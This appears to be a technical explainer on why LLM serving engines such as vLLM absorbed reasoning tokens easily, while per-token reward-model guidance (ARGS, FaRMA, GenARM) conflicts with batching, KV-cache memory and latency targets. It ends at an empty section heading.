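# Why language-model serving systems adopted reasoning tokens but not decoding guided by a reward model

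## What does a serving engine do, and where can extra computation enter?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers who want better answers can train a bigger model or spend more computation while an existing model answers, which is called test-time scaling. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) divides test-time scaling methods into internal and external ones. Internal methods have the model write a long chain of thought before it answers. External methods have it generate several candidates, then use a second model, often a reward model, to score them so that the system can keep the best.

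Reasoning tokens and decoding guided by a reward model both use more computation on each request, and both can improve answers. Jeong and colleagues report that a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 60.6% to 76.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, when a reward model guided its search among eight candidates. Yet only the long chain of thought became a standard feature of commercial models, and vendors bill for it. Reward models that guide an answer while the user waits have stayed mostly in research papers. The usual explanation is that they are too slow. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the software that runs a language model does at each moment, and what would have to wait while a reward model ran.

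### One request, from prompt to last token

That software is a serving engine, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM that runs a model on GPUs for many users at once. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The server splits the prompt into tokens and puts the request in a waiting queue. A scheduler then picks requests for the engine's next step and reserves memory for them.

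A new request begins with prefill, a single pass of the model over all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In every layer, the attention mechanism computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, which the model uses to take that token into account when it processes later ones. A token's vectors do not change when more text follows it, so the engine stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

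Prefill ends with a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The engine turns them into probabilities and samples one token, under settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest candidates. From there the request enters the decode loop. Each decode step passes only the newest token through the model, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, reads the whole cache of the request, and produces logits for the next token. The engine cannot skip ahead, because the model defines the probability of a text as a product in which every factor depends on all the tokens before it:

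P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After each step, the engine checks whether the request has finished. A request finishes when the model produces its end-of-text token, reaches a length limit, or writes a stop string that the user chose. If the user asked for streaming, the engine sends each new token as soon as the model produces it. When the request ends, the engine returns its share of the KV cache to a common pool for other requests to use.

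### Why decoding is cheap only in company

Prefill and decoding run the same model but strain different parts of the GPU. To compute one new token, a decode step has to read all the model's weights from memory. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how long this takes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The weights take up 14 GB at 16-bit precision and the memory delivers 2,039 GB per second, so reading them once takes about 7 milliseconds. A lone user can therefore get at most about 145 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes only about 0.045 milliseconds per token, because each token needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 14 billion in all, and the chip can perform up to 312 trillion per second.

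Since a GPU overlaps reading and calculating, the slower of the two sets the pace. For a step that processes B tokens at once on this hardware:

step time ≈ max(7 ms, 0.045 ms × B)

Up to about 150 tokens, extra tokens add almost no time to a step, because the GPU has to read the weights anyway. Beyond that crossover, the step's duration grows in proportion to B. A prompt of a few thousand tokens is far past the crossover, so arithmetic limits its prefill, while decoding for a single user has B = 1 and is limited by memory bandwidth. The 150-token figure is a rough estimate. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical crossover for an A100 near 200 tokens, but reports an observed crossover of 500 to 600 when the model is split across more GPUs, which adds fixed overheads.

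The B tokens can come from different users. If a hundred people are each waiting for their next token, the engine can run all hundred requests through the model in one step, reading the weights once, in about the time one request would take. Agrawal and colleagues measured this effect on Mistral-7B with 1,024-token prompts. Decode throughput rose almost linearly with the number of requests in the batch, whereas a single request nearly saturated prefill. Most engines therefore batch requests from many users, which *SiFAR* (2026) describes as trading some latency for higher total throughput.

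Batching lets requests share the work of reading the model's weights, but each request has its own KV cache, and the engine has to read all of it at every step. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes how this reading grows with sequence length, which means long texts slow the step down even in a well-filled batch.

The cache also takes up GPU memory, which limits how many requests can be served at once. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that one token of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT needs 800 KB of cache, or 1.6 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. On an A100 with 40 GB, the weights occupy 26 GB and about 12 GB remain for the cache. That is enough for seven full-length requests, far too few to keep the arithmetic units busy.

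Two inventions made large batches practical. The first was continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave a batch after every pass of the model. Earlier engines held a batch together until its longest request had finished, so new requests could not take the places of short ones that finished early. Agrawal and colleagues credit the change to Orca, a serving system from 2022, and engines such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM adopted it. The second invention was PagedAttention. Kwon and colleagues found that existing systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest output a request might produce, so only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens. Their engine, vLLM, borrows paging from operating systems and allocates memory as the text grows, in small blocks of 16 tokens by default. In their tests, vLLM delivered two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer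 and Orca at the same latency, though they had to write their own version of Orca because the original was not public.

With continuous batching, all the requests in a step finish it together, so one slow piece of work, including anything added to the loop, delays them all. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, Falcon-180B took about 200 milliseconds for a decode step with 32 requests and about 1,150 milliseconds for the prefill of a single 4,000-token prompt. Users whose decoding waits for such a prefill see their text freeze. To avoid this, Agrawal and colleagues built Sarathi-Serve, a scheduler that cuts long prompts into chunks and runs one chunk alongside the ongoing decodes. vLLM's newer scheduler goes further by treating prompt tokens and output tokens alike. With small models on fast hardware, steps are so short that ordinary CPU housekeeping between them takes up a noticeable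 part of the total time. vLLM's developers give a GPU time of about 5 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100.

### The limits an operator commits to

Operators judge a deployment by its throughput and by how long each user waits. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests the whole system completes per second. Time per output token is the interval between successive tokens of one request once generation has begun. Engineers usually measure the initial wait as time to first token, which ends at the first output token of any kind. If a model writes hidden reasoning before its answer, the user can't see that token. Time to first visible token matches the user's experience because it runs from sending the request to seeing the answer begin.

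Operators set limits on these waits, known as service-level objectives, because a user is usually waiting for the output. Lian and colleagues report that chat services typically aim for a first token within 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and coding assistants and voice agents within 200 milliseconds. After that, 50 to 100 milliseconds per token keeps pace with reading. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, builds similar limits into its tests and applies them at the 99th percentile, so only one case in a hundred may exceed them. In the interactive test for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds and later ones at intervals of at most 15 milliseconds. The looser server test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. The 15-millisecond limit is faster than anyone reads, presumably because much of a reasoning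 model's output is intermediate reasoning that the user waits through but does not read.

Agrawal and colleagues define a system's capacity as the highest request rate it can sustain while meeting its latency targets. If each step gets slower, the operator has to admit fewer users per GPU to meet those targets, which raises the cost of serving each user.

How much latency limits reduce throughput depends on the traffic. Lian and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H20 GPUs, with contexts of 64,000 tokens, and simulated software agents that send each request as soon as the previous one returns. Throughput fell from 5,130 tokens per second with no limit to 2,050 under their strictest limit on the wait for the first token. They designed this workload as the worst case. When they spaced requests the way human users do, a typical production setting reduced throughput by only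 1.9%. Agents don't read their output as it arrives, so they benefit from finishing the whole task sooner but not from a faster first token.

### Where the extra computation goes

Reasoning tokens are the working a model writes before its answer. Products often hide them or show a summary. They add computation by making the decode loop run more times, and the user or developer can often adjust how many. GPT-OSS 120B has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which MLCommons selects through the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of a conversation. MLCommons uses the high setting for its accuracy test on hard mathematics, science and coding problems, and allows up to 32,768 output tokens. It uses the low setting for its speed test, in which the model summarises medical articles and writes 1,250 tokens on average.

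A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt x and a text y and returns a score r(x, y). Its developers usually train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or whether an answer is correct. Some reward models score only finished answers, while a process reward model scores each step of a partial solution, so it can be used before the solution is complete. In either case the text already exists, so the reward model can process it in one parallel pass. Jeong and colleagues therefore class this scoring as a prefill-only workload, with no decode loop.

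Laboratories also use reward models in training, when no user is waiting for the score. Reward-guided decoding is any procedure that uses the scores during a request to decide what the user receives. Its forms differ in how much text the language model generates between scores.

**Per-token guidance** puts the reward model between the logits and the sampling. Engines already allow code to change the logits at this point, and such code is called a logits processor. Gordic describes one common use, in which the output has to obey a grammar: the engine sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity, and sampling can then only pick a permitted one. A reward model in the same position would take the text so far, extend it by each of several candidate tokens, and score every extension. In a simple version, the new score of a candidate token v is

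logit(v) + w · r(x, y + v)

where y + v is the text so far followed by v, and the weight w sets how strongly the reward model pulls on the choice. The engine cannot sample the token until these scores have arrived, and it needs a fresh set for the next one.

**Per-step guidance** applies the reward model after the language model has written a whole step of a solution, such as one line of a derivation. Jeong and colleagues describe a common version, a beam search with a process reward model. Suppose the search keeps four candidates and has a branching factor of two. The language model writes a first step for each candidate, the process reward model scores the steps, and the two best candidates survive. Each survivor branches into two different continuations, making four candidates again, and the cycle repeats until there are four complete solutions. The search returns the one with the highest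 weighted sum of step scores. Conventional beam search, which vLLM supported from the start, prunes after every token and ranks candidates by the language model's own probabilities. Both searches use the same memory operations, in which the engine copies a sequence, appends to it, or deletes it and frees its blocks.

**Per-answer guidance** waits until the language model has finished. Its standard form is best-of-N. The model generates N independent answers y₁, …, y_N to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns

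the yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

The engine generates the N answers like any other sequences, and with paged memory they can share a single copy of the prompt's cache. Scoring can take place outside the engine, in an application that collects the answers, sends them to a reward model on another machine and returns the one with the highest score. According to Jeong and colleagues, the weakness of best-of-N is that the reward model scores only finished answers, so it cannot steer the language model away from a mistake halfway through.

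## Why could engines run reasoning tokens with little change?

A reasoning model generates its reasoning with the same weights, vocabulary and decode loop as its answer. A marker in the text separates the two, but the engine processes it like any other token and continues decoding. The engine also processes reasoning tokens in the same batches as tokens from other requests, and it does not need to run a second model.

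### One number per request

The scheduler in vLLM's current version, V1, is a concrete case. vLLM's developers announced V1 in January 2025 as a rewrite of the engine's core. Each scheduling decision is a small table that pairs every request with the number of tokens to process for it in the next step. A comment in the code, which a user quotes in *VLLM V1 Scheduler* on the project's forum, explains that the scheduler has no separate prefill and decoding phases. It keeps two counts for each request. One is the number of tokens the engine has already processed. The other is the number the request contains:

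prompt tokens + output tokens + speculative tokens

Speculative tokens are guesses at the next few tokens that take little compute to produce, and the model checks them in a single pass. The difference between the two counts is the work still to do.

Suppose a request has a 1,000-token prompt and a step has room for 600 of those tokens. The engine processes 600 tokens in the first step and the other 400 in the second, after which the model produces its first output token. Without speculation, each later step processes one token for the request, so its entry in the table is 1. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-token answer, the entry stays at 1. The table doesn't record whether a token is part of the reasoning or the answer, and the engine can schedule the request without that information.

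V1's developers did not have to plan for reasoning to get this result. Their announcement lists chunked prefill, prefix caching and speculative decoding as suited to the design, and does not mention reasoning models. The first release lacked several features, including speculative decoding, but it could run standard models such as Llama, and many open reasoning models are fine-tuned versions of these.

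*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how similar reasoning tokens and ordinary tokens are to serve. It compared ordinary models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with versions of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Both kinds ran on vLLM and SGLang, using three eight-GPU servers with RTX 4090s, RTX A6000s and 40 GB A100s. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 32 requests at a time, the engine produced tokens at nearly the same rate for both 70-billion-parameter models, 352 per second for the reasoning model and 346 for the ordinary one. The reasoning model took 131 seconds instead of 77 because it wrote twice as many tokens.

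A chain of thought also stays within one request. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) compared it with agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and use tools such as a search engine or a calculator between calls. They ran Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM on a single A100. The chain of thought needed one model call per request, while the tool-using agents averaged 9.2 calls and an agent that searched a tree of possible actions averaged 71. Each of those calls is an ordinary request, but someone has to write and run the software that coordinates them. A chain of thought doesn't need that software because the engine's existing decode loop generates it from start to finish.

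### What developers built around the engine

The model's output is a single stream of text, but an application needs to separate the thinking from the answer. Engines therefore gained reasoning parsers, which find the markers and split the text into two fields. An early version of vLLM's documentation page for this feature, *Reasoning Outputs*, lists only the DeepSeek R1 series and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. vLLM has since added parsers for other model families. When a user streams the output, each chunk carries the thinking in its own field, according to the vLLM forum thread *How to get thinking content in qwen3.5 thinking*. The serving software of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning framework, streams thinking the same way.

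The parser can even run outside the engine. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for coordinating engines across many GPUs, has its own parser, and NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* explains how to use it with SGLang, TensorRT-LLM or vLLM. Structured output needs closer coordination with sampling. If a user asks for JSON, the grammar must constrain the answer but not the thinking, so the code that enforces it must start only when the thinking ends.

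Vendors also had to decide how much of the reasoning to show. OpenAI describes its choices in *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers who use GPT-5.5 and similar models. The company withholds the raw reasoning tokens, reports how many the model wrote, and returns a summary only on request. Developers who do not let OpenAI store their data can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request.

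Output limits also had to grow. OpenAI says a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It says these count towards both the output limit and the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once. A limit that suited an ordinary model can therefore run out before the user sees any text. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

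Multi-turn conversations require a rule for which reasoning to keep. In OpenAI's basic multi-turn example, the next turn includes the earlier messages and answers but not the reasoning behind them. But when the model calls functions in the developer's own software, OpenAI recommends passing back all the reasoning since the user's last message so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

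After old thinking is dropped, the engine has to recompute the KV cache for the answer that followed it. Prefix caching lets a new request reuse the cache of an earlier one only up to the first token at which the two texts differ, and the answer's keys and values depend on the thinking that came before it. Prefilling the answer again takes one parallel pass over perhaps a few hundred tokens. Keeping the thinking would take up space in the context window and memory for the rest of the conversation.

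Apart from the grammar case, all of this work involves processing text before it enters the engine or after it leaves. The model's forward pass, sampling and batching did not change.

### Long outputs in limited memory

The larger difficulty was the load on GPU memory, because reasoning makes outputs longer and the engine keeps a request's whole cache in memory until the request ends. *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2026) contrasts this with classical scheduling problems, in which each job needs a fixed amount of resources. A language model's cache grows as it generates tokens, so a batch that fits in memory now may not fit a thousand steps later.

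The cost grows faster than the output does. At its i-th decode step, a request with p prompt tokens holds about p + i tokens in the cache. Over an output of n tokens, it therefore occupies

pn + n(n + 1)/2

token-steps of memory, where one token-step is one token held for one step. With a 200-token prompt, an output of 400 tokens comes to about 160,000 token-steps and an output of 4,000 tokens to about 8.8 million. Ten times the output ties up 55 times as much memory over time.

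Newer model designs absorbed part of this. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give the cache size per token for Llama and Qwen models as

2 · L · H · d · b bytes

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads per layer (the parts of the attention mechanism that store separate keys and values), d the dimension of each head and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts keys and values separately. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and 8 such heads of dimension 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes, which makes 256 KiB per token. That is about a third of the 800 KB that Kwon and colleagues calculated for OPT, a model less than half its size. DeepSeek-R1 stores a compressed form of its keys and values and needs only about 69 KiB. Even so, 10,000 tokens take up 2.4 GiB in Qwen3-32B and 0.65 GiB in DeepSeek-R1.

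When memory runs out, the engine must preempt a request, removing it from the batch so that others can continue. vLLM discards the request's cache and recomputes it when space becomes free. The alternative is to move the cache to CPU memory and back, but vLLM's developers dropped this from V1 as unnecessary in the simpler design.

Shi and colleagues measured how preemption affects long reasoning. They sent 399 olympiad-level math problems to Qwen3-32B on eight H200 GPUs, at four requests per second. Half of the outputs were at least 17,089 tokens long, and a request of that length holds over 4 GiB of cache. Under vLLM's default method, the typical request never paused for more than a quarter of a second. But 23.2% of requests stalled for over a minute, and 15.9% for over five minutes, while other requests used the memory they had freed. The longest pause lasted more than 13 minutes. LMCache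 and SGLang's HiCache, which do save cache data in CPU memory, left about as many requests stalled.

This test was harsh because all the requests arrived within about 100 seconds, and Shi and colleagues note that it does not measure how much traffic a system could sustain. Admitting fewer requests at once prevents stalls but makes requests wait longer to start. In a test with problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, a limit of 64 unfinished requests per copy of the model delayed the first output by 261 seconds on average.

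Their own scheduler, Stint, saves a preempted request's cache in CPU memory, prioritises the request that has stalled longest, and lets it generate at least 64 new tokens (or finish) before preempting it again. With Stint, no request paused for more than 50 seconds and throughput rose by 12%, but the typical request's longest pause grew to about 30 seconds and peak CPU memory use rose from 328 to 1,357 GiB. Stint did not help with tasks that have short outputs, such as summarisation.

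Li and colleagues saw memory pressure on older hardware too. The share of cache memory used by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model swung between 3% and 70% in extreme cases, while ordinary models typically stayed below 3%. When they timed requests to imitate the bursts of real traffic, the reasoning models' cache use stayed near 100% for long periods, and some new requests had to queue.

Output length also became harder to predict, because models generate more tokens on difficult problems. In one of Li and colleagues' logs, an engine produced 650 tokens per second for 14 running requests. Eighty seconds later, only four requests remained and output had dropped to 174 tokens per second. Each request still advanced at about 45 tokens per second, so the remaining four ran no faster and most of the GPU's capacity went unused. This waste came partly from the test, which sent new requests only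 after a whole batch had finished. With steady traffic, continuous batching would fill the empty slots with new requests, as long as there was enough memory.

### Old optimisations for a longer loop

Reasoning made models run the token-generation loop for longer, and engineers had already spent years making that loop faster, so most of their earlier work still applied. Li and colleagues tried existing optimizations on reasoning models without redesigning them. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision reduced memory use and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by at most about 3% on most datasets. One 4-bit method did about as well except on AIME problems, where accuracy fell by 15 to 25%. A simple form of speculative decoding, which guesses the next tokens by finding repeated phrases in the text, shortened the total running time at every model size they tested but reduced throughput.

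Other results depended on model size. Prefix caching sped up models of 14 billion parameters and above but slowed down the 7-billion-parameter one. Storing the KV cache at 8-bit precision did little harm to the larger models, but the smallest lost almost all its accuracy. Li and colleagues do not establish why. They also report that EAGLE, a more advanced method of speculative decoding, did not yet work with reasoning models in the engines of the time.

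Some operators run prefill and decoding on separate GPUs so that the two do not slow each other down. With one GPU for each, this popular optimisation reduced throughput for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500 from 233 to 134 tokens per second. The prompts were short and the outputs long, so the prefill GPU was mostly idle while the decoding GPU did nearly all the work. A different ratio of GPUs might have avoided this, but vLLM supported only one of each at the time.

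### Minutes before the first visible word

Even with these optimisations, the model still finishes thinking before the user sees an answer. Li and colleagues measured the time to the first visible token, assuming that a product hides the reasoning. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter pair, with up to 32 requests at a time and a limit of 8,192 output tokens. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The token averages are calculated from the totals they report for three runs.

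| Dataset | Average output tokens, ordinary → reasoning | Seconds to first visible token, ordinary → reasoning | Accuracy, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 203 → 412 | 0.23 → 9.5 | 93% → 89% |
| MATH-500 | 550 → 2,071 | 0.25 → 83 | 61% → 62% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,173 → 5,977 | 0.26 → 246 | 28% → 51% |
| GPQA | 777 → 5,502 | 0.53 → 229 | 53% → 32% |

The wait led to a large improvement only on AIME. The poor result on GPQA is probably due to the token limit. Requests there averaged 5,502 tokens, so many likely reached the limit of 8,192 before they had an answer. When Li and colleagues set the limit at 4,096, accuracy on GPQA was only 23%.

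These waits would be shorter on a commercial service with newer GPUs, but still long. At 15 milliseconds per token, the limit in MLPerf's interactive test for GPT-OSS, 6,000 tokens take 90 seconds. Time to first token does not include this wait. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, vLLM produced the first token after 49 milliseconds on average, but an output of median length then took almost 11 minutes at the median pace of 38 milliseconds per token.

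Benchmarks needed few changes to handle reasoning outputs. In April 2025, a co-chair of the MLPerf inference group told AIwire (2025) that a critical measure of a chatbot is whether it feels responsive, including how quickly it starts to reply. MLPerf's next round added a test with DeepSeek-R1, for which MLCommons kept the metrics it had used for Llama 2 70B, an older model without built-in reasoning. According to NVIDIA, the server version of the test requires the first token within 2 seconds and at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user after that. The average output in this test is 3,880 tokens, which takes more than five minutes at the minimum speed. If a reasoning token counts as the first token, as the metric's name implies, a system can pass while its user waits minutes for the answer to begin.

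Operators of reasoning models accepted much longer waits for visible text than the 2 seconds that Lian and colleagues report as the usual limit for chat, though not for every use. MLCommons added an interactive test for DeepSeek-R1 in 2026 because demand for fast responses from reasoning models was growing. OpenAI recommends turning reasoning off for some tasks where delay matters most, such as voice, and reserves the highest effort setting for work that can run in the background. For applications in between, it suggests having the model write a short visible preamble before it thinks further. The user sees text sooner, although the full answer takes just as long.

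## What happens when a reward model is consulted at every token?

Reasoning tokens suit a serving engine because the engine runs one model and handles every token the same way. Guiding each token with a reward model adds a second model to the decode loop, which must run after the language model computes the logits and before the engine samples a token.

Decoding guided by a reward model appeals to developers because it lets them change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Normally they train the model itself on human preferences, and have to train it again when the preference data change. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can instead train a separate reward model on the preferences and use its scores to adjust the choice of each token.

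In the standard version, producing one token takes five steps:

1. The language model processes the text so far and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The system keeps the k most likely tokens, for example ten.
3. It appends each of them to the text so far, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token.
4. The reward model scores all k texts.
5. The system adds the weighted reward to each candidate's log-probability and samples the next token from the result.

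The adjusted score of a candidate token v is

log p(v | x, y) + w · r(x, y, v)

This is the earlier formula for per-token guidance, with the language model's log-probability in place of the logit. The substitution doesn't change the result, because the two differ only by a constant that all candidates share. r is still the reward for the prompt x and the answer y extended by v, and w is the reward's weight.

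Rashid and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the unfinished sentence "Cheating on an exam". The language model gives "requires" a score of 0.6, "is" 0.5 and "can" 0.3, while the reward model gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Adding the reward scores with a weight of 1 gives totals of 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6. If the system samples among these three words, the chance of "is" rises from 34% to 41%, making it more likely than "requires". The guided text goes on to call cheating unethical.

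The method comes from two papers. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained a reward model to score unfinished text. The model's computation for each token depends only on the text up to that point, so it can be cached and reused as the text grows. They reported that a small reward model added little computation when guiding a very large language model. In *ARGS*, Khanov and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary reward model trained only on complete answers. Developers then don't have to train a special one, but the model must score unfinished text, which is unlike its training data.

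### Where the reward model collides with the engine

The most basic problem is GPU memory. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB of a 40 GB GPU. A reward model of the same size would need a second GPU. A smaller one might fit, but it would leave less memory for the language model's KV cache, so fewer requests could run at once.

The reward model also needs its own KV cache, because its weights produce different keys and values from the same text. Without this cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every candidate token. The cache lets it process only the k candidates at each step, after which the system keeps the entries for the chosen token and discards the rest.

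The two models also have to take turns, because each needs the other's output. Even on separate GPUs, each model sits idle while the other runs, unless the operator alternates between two batches.

By the earlier estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 takes about 7 milliseconds to run a decode step for 64 requests. A reward model of the same size that scores ten candidates per request has to process 640 tokens, well past the crossover of about 150, so it takes about 29 milliseconds. The full step then takes about 36 milliseconds, not counting attention over earlier text or communication between the models. A person reading the answer might not notice, since Lian and colleagues put the pace of reading at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token. But the operator gets only a fifth of the previous throughput from the language model.

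If the reward model runs in a separate program, the CPU has to pass data between it and the engine at every token. Engine developers try hard to avoid such exchanges. In vLLM, the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU executes the current one. *Model Runner V2*, a rewrite of the part of vLLM that executes the model, is designed to remove every point at which the CPU and GPU wait for each other. In one test, moving the preparation of inputs to the GPU raised throughput by 56%. The test used a tiny model on a very fast GPU to make CPU overhead stand out, so typical gains would be smaller.

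The two models may also split text into tokens differently. Suppose the language model has generated "un" and "fold" is a candidate for the next token. A reward model with another tokenizer might represent "unfold" as a single token. The system would have to convert each candidate back to text and tokenize it again, and the new token could replace one already in the reward model's cache. Reward models for chat also require the conversation to be in a particular template, often with a marker that ends the answer. Adding that marker after every candidate presents an unfinished sentence as a complete answer.

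The delay also affects requests that do not use the reward model. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, the engine applies logits processors to the logits of the whole batch before sampling. If one request in a batch of 64 needs reward scores, the other 63 wait for them too. An operator could put guided requests in a separate batch, but the system would then have to read the language model's weights once for each batch.

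### Replacing ten calls with one

Rashid and colleagues describe the repeated scoring as an inner loop within decoding and count the calls it adds. To summarise a Reddit post, ARGS called the language model about 60 times and the reward model about 597 times, which is about ten reward-model calls per token.

FaRMA is a reward model with the architecture of a language model. It returns a score for every possible next token rather than one score for the text it receives, so one call on the text so far replaces k calls on extended versions of it. Generating the same summaries took about 53 calls each to the language model and the reward model. The two models can also run at the same time on separate GPUs because both take the same text as input, but the engine still has to wait for the slower one before sampling the next token.

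A faster reward model is useful only if it can judge unfinished text. Members of the same team had earlier found that a reward model trained on complete answers can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. They therefore built PARGS, which learns from partial answers, assuming that the opening of a preferred answer is better than the opening of a rejected one. This assumption can fail when a good answer and several bad ones begin the same way, because the shared opening then appears mostly in rejected answers.

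Another method, controlled decoding (CD), scores an opening by the average reward of the answers that the language model would produce from it. Suppose one opening is equally likely to lead to an answer with a reward of 6 or −6, while another always leads to an answer with a reward of 4. CD scores them 0 and 4 and ranks the second higher, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

FaRMA instead scores an opening by its best possible continuation, which would give 6 and 4. Its training enforces the rule

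V(x, y) = the highest V(x, y + v) over all tokens v,

where V is the value that FaRMA assigns to a partial answer. Training alternates between two tasks. On pairs of complete answers, the model learns to score the preferred one higher. On partial answers, it learns to match its score for the text so far to the highest score among the possible next tokens. An ordinary reward model would need a separate call for every token in the vocabulary to find that maximum, whereas FaRMA needs only one.

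Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training and a flexible enough model, FaRMA gives an opening that can lead to the best answer a score at least as high as any other opening's. This ranking is right only if later guidance can steer the text to that answer. If the language model continues mostly by chance, the first opening in the example is worth 0 on average, and the second should score higher, as it does under CD.

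FaRMA was tested on two main tasks. A Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters answered prompts from Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues. A reward model separate from FaRMA's own graded the results. The table, which gives figures from the February 2025 preprint, also includes CARDS, which consults the reward model less than once per token, and DPO and PPO, which train the language model itself on the preferences.

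| Method | Summaries: average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries | Dialogue: average reward | Minutes for 50 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CD | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

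FaRMA was five to six times as fast as ARGS and earned higher rewards. A version with a reward model half the size of the language model finished the dialogues in 3 minutes, but its reward fell to 1.41, level with ARGS. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took 5 minutes without guidance, 11 with FaRMA and 48 with ARGS. FaRMA's answers to the same prompt were about as varied as the original model's, or more so, while CARDS's answers were much less varied.

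The comparison with DPO and PPO matters more for deployment because a model trained with either method answers at its original speed and needs no second model. Its rewards are too close to FaRMA's to tell apart, given standard errors of 0.14 to 0.22.

The training times reported by Rashid and colleagues do not clearly support their claim that DPO and PPO take more compute to train than FaRMA. For the summaries, FaRMA trained for 70 minutes on four A40 GPUs, or 280 GPU-minutes, while DPO took 150 minutes on one A40. DPO had the advantage of LoRA, which makes training less demanding by updating only a small set of added weights. PPO took 106 minutes on a single A100, a faster GPU. A reward model could still save training if developers used it to guide several language models, or if they wanted to switch between preferences without storing a different version of the language model for each.

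The timings are also weak evidence of how fast a production engine would be. Rashid and colleagues report averages of 19.4 seconds per summary for the older methods and 2.99 seconds for FaRMA. Multiplied by 100 summaries, these averages match the totals in the table, so the test apparently generated one answer at a time. If so, FaRMA took about 56 milliseconds per token, eight times the A100 estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model, although the two models here had only about 2 billion parameters together. Even allowing for slower GPUs, software overhead probably took up much of the time. A better implementation could reduce that overhead, but a full batch would add the conflicts described above, which this test did not measure.

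### Reward models that work like language models

Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed the other main remedy in *GenARM*. They build the reward model as a language model, which they call an autoregressive reward model, and define the reward of a complete answer as a sum over its tokens:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log pᵣ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here pᵣ is the probability that the reward model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers train it on pairs of complete answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher sum. During decoding, the score of a candidate becomes

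log p(v | x, y) + w · log pᵣ(v | x, y)

One pass of the reward model gives the second term for every token in the vocabulary, as with FaRMA. The reward model can also use the caching and batching that engines already have for language models. Xu and colleagues show that, under the usual training objective, which penalises straying from the original model, this form of reward can in principle guide a frozen language model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. In their experiments, guidance with this reward matched methods that train the language model, and a smaller reward model could guide a larger language model.

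FaRMA and GenARM both remove the factor of k. In the earlier example, a reward model of the same size would process 64 tokens at each step instead of 640, so it would take about 7 milliseconds instead of 29. The step would last 14 milliseconds if the two models ran one after the other, and little more than 7 if they ran at the same time on separate GPUs. Either way, the operator needs memory for a second set of weights and a second cache.

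FaRMA and GenARM leave different problems unsolved. FaRMA must predict the best ending of a text that the language model has barely begun, and an error can misdirect the answer from its first words. GenARM avoids this prediction, but its training data only show which complete answer people preferred, so training has to infer how much each token contributed to that preference. Both methods score a fixed vocabulary, which has to match the language model's. An operator therefore cannot simply attach the best existing reward model, and someone has to train a suitable one for each family of language models.

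### What vLLM changed

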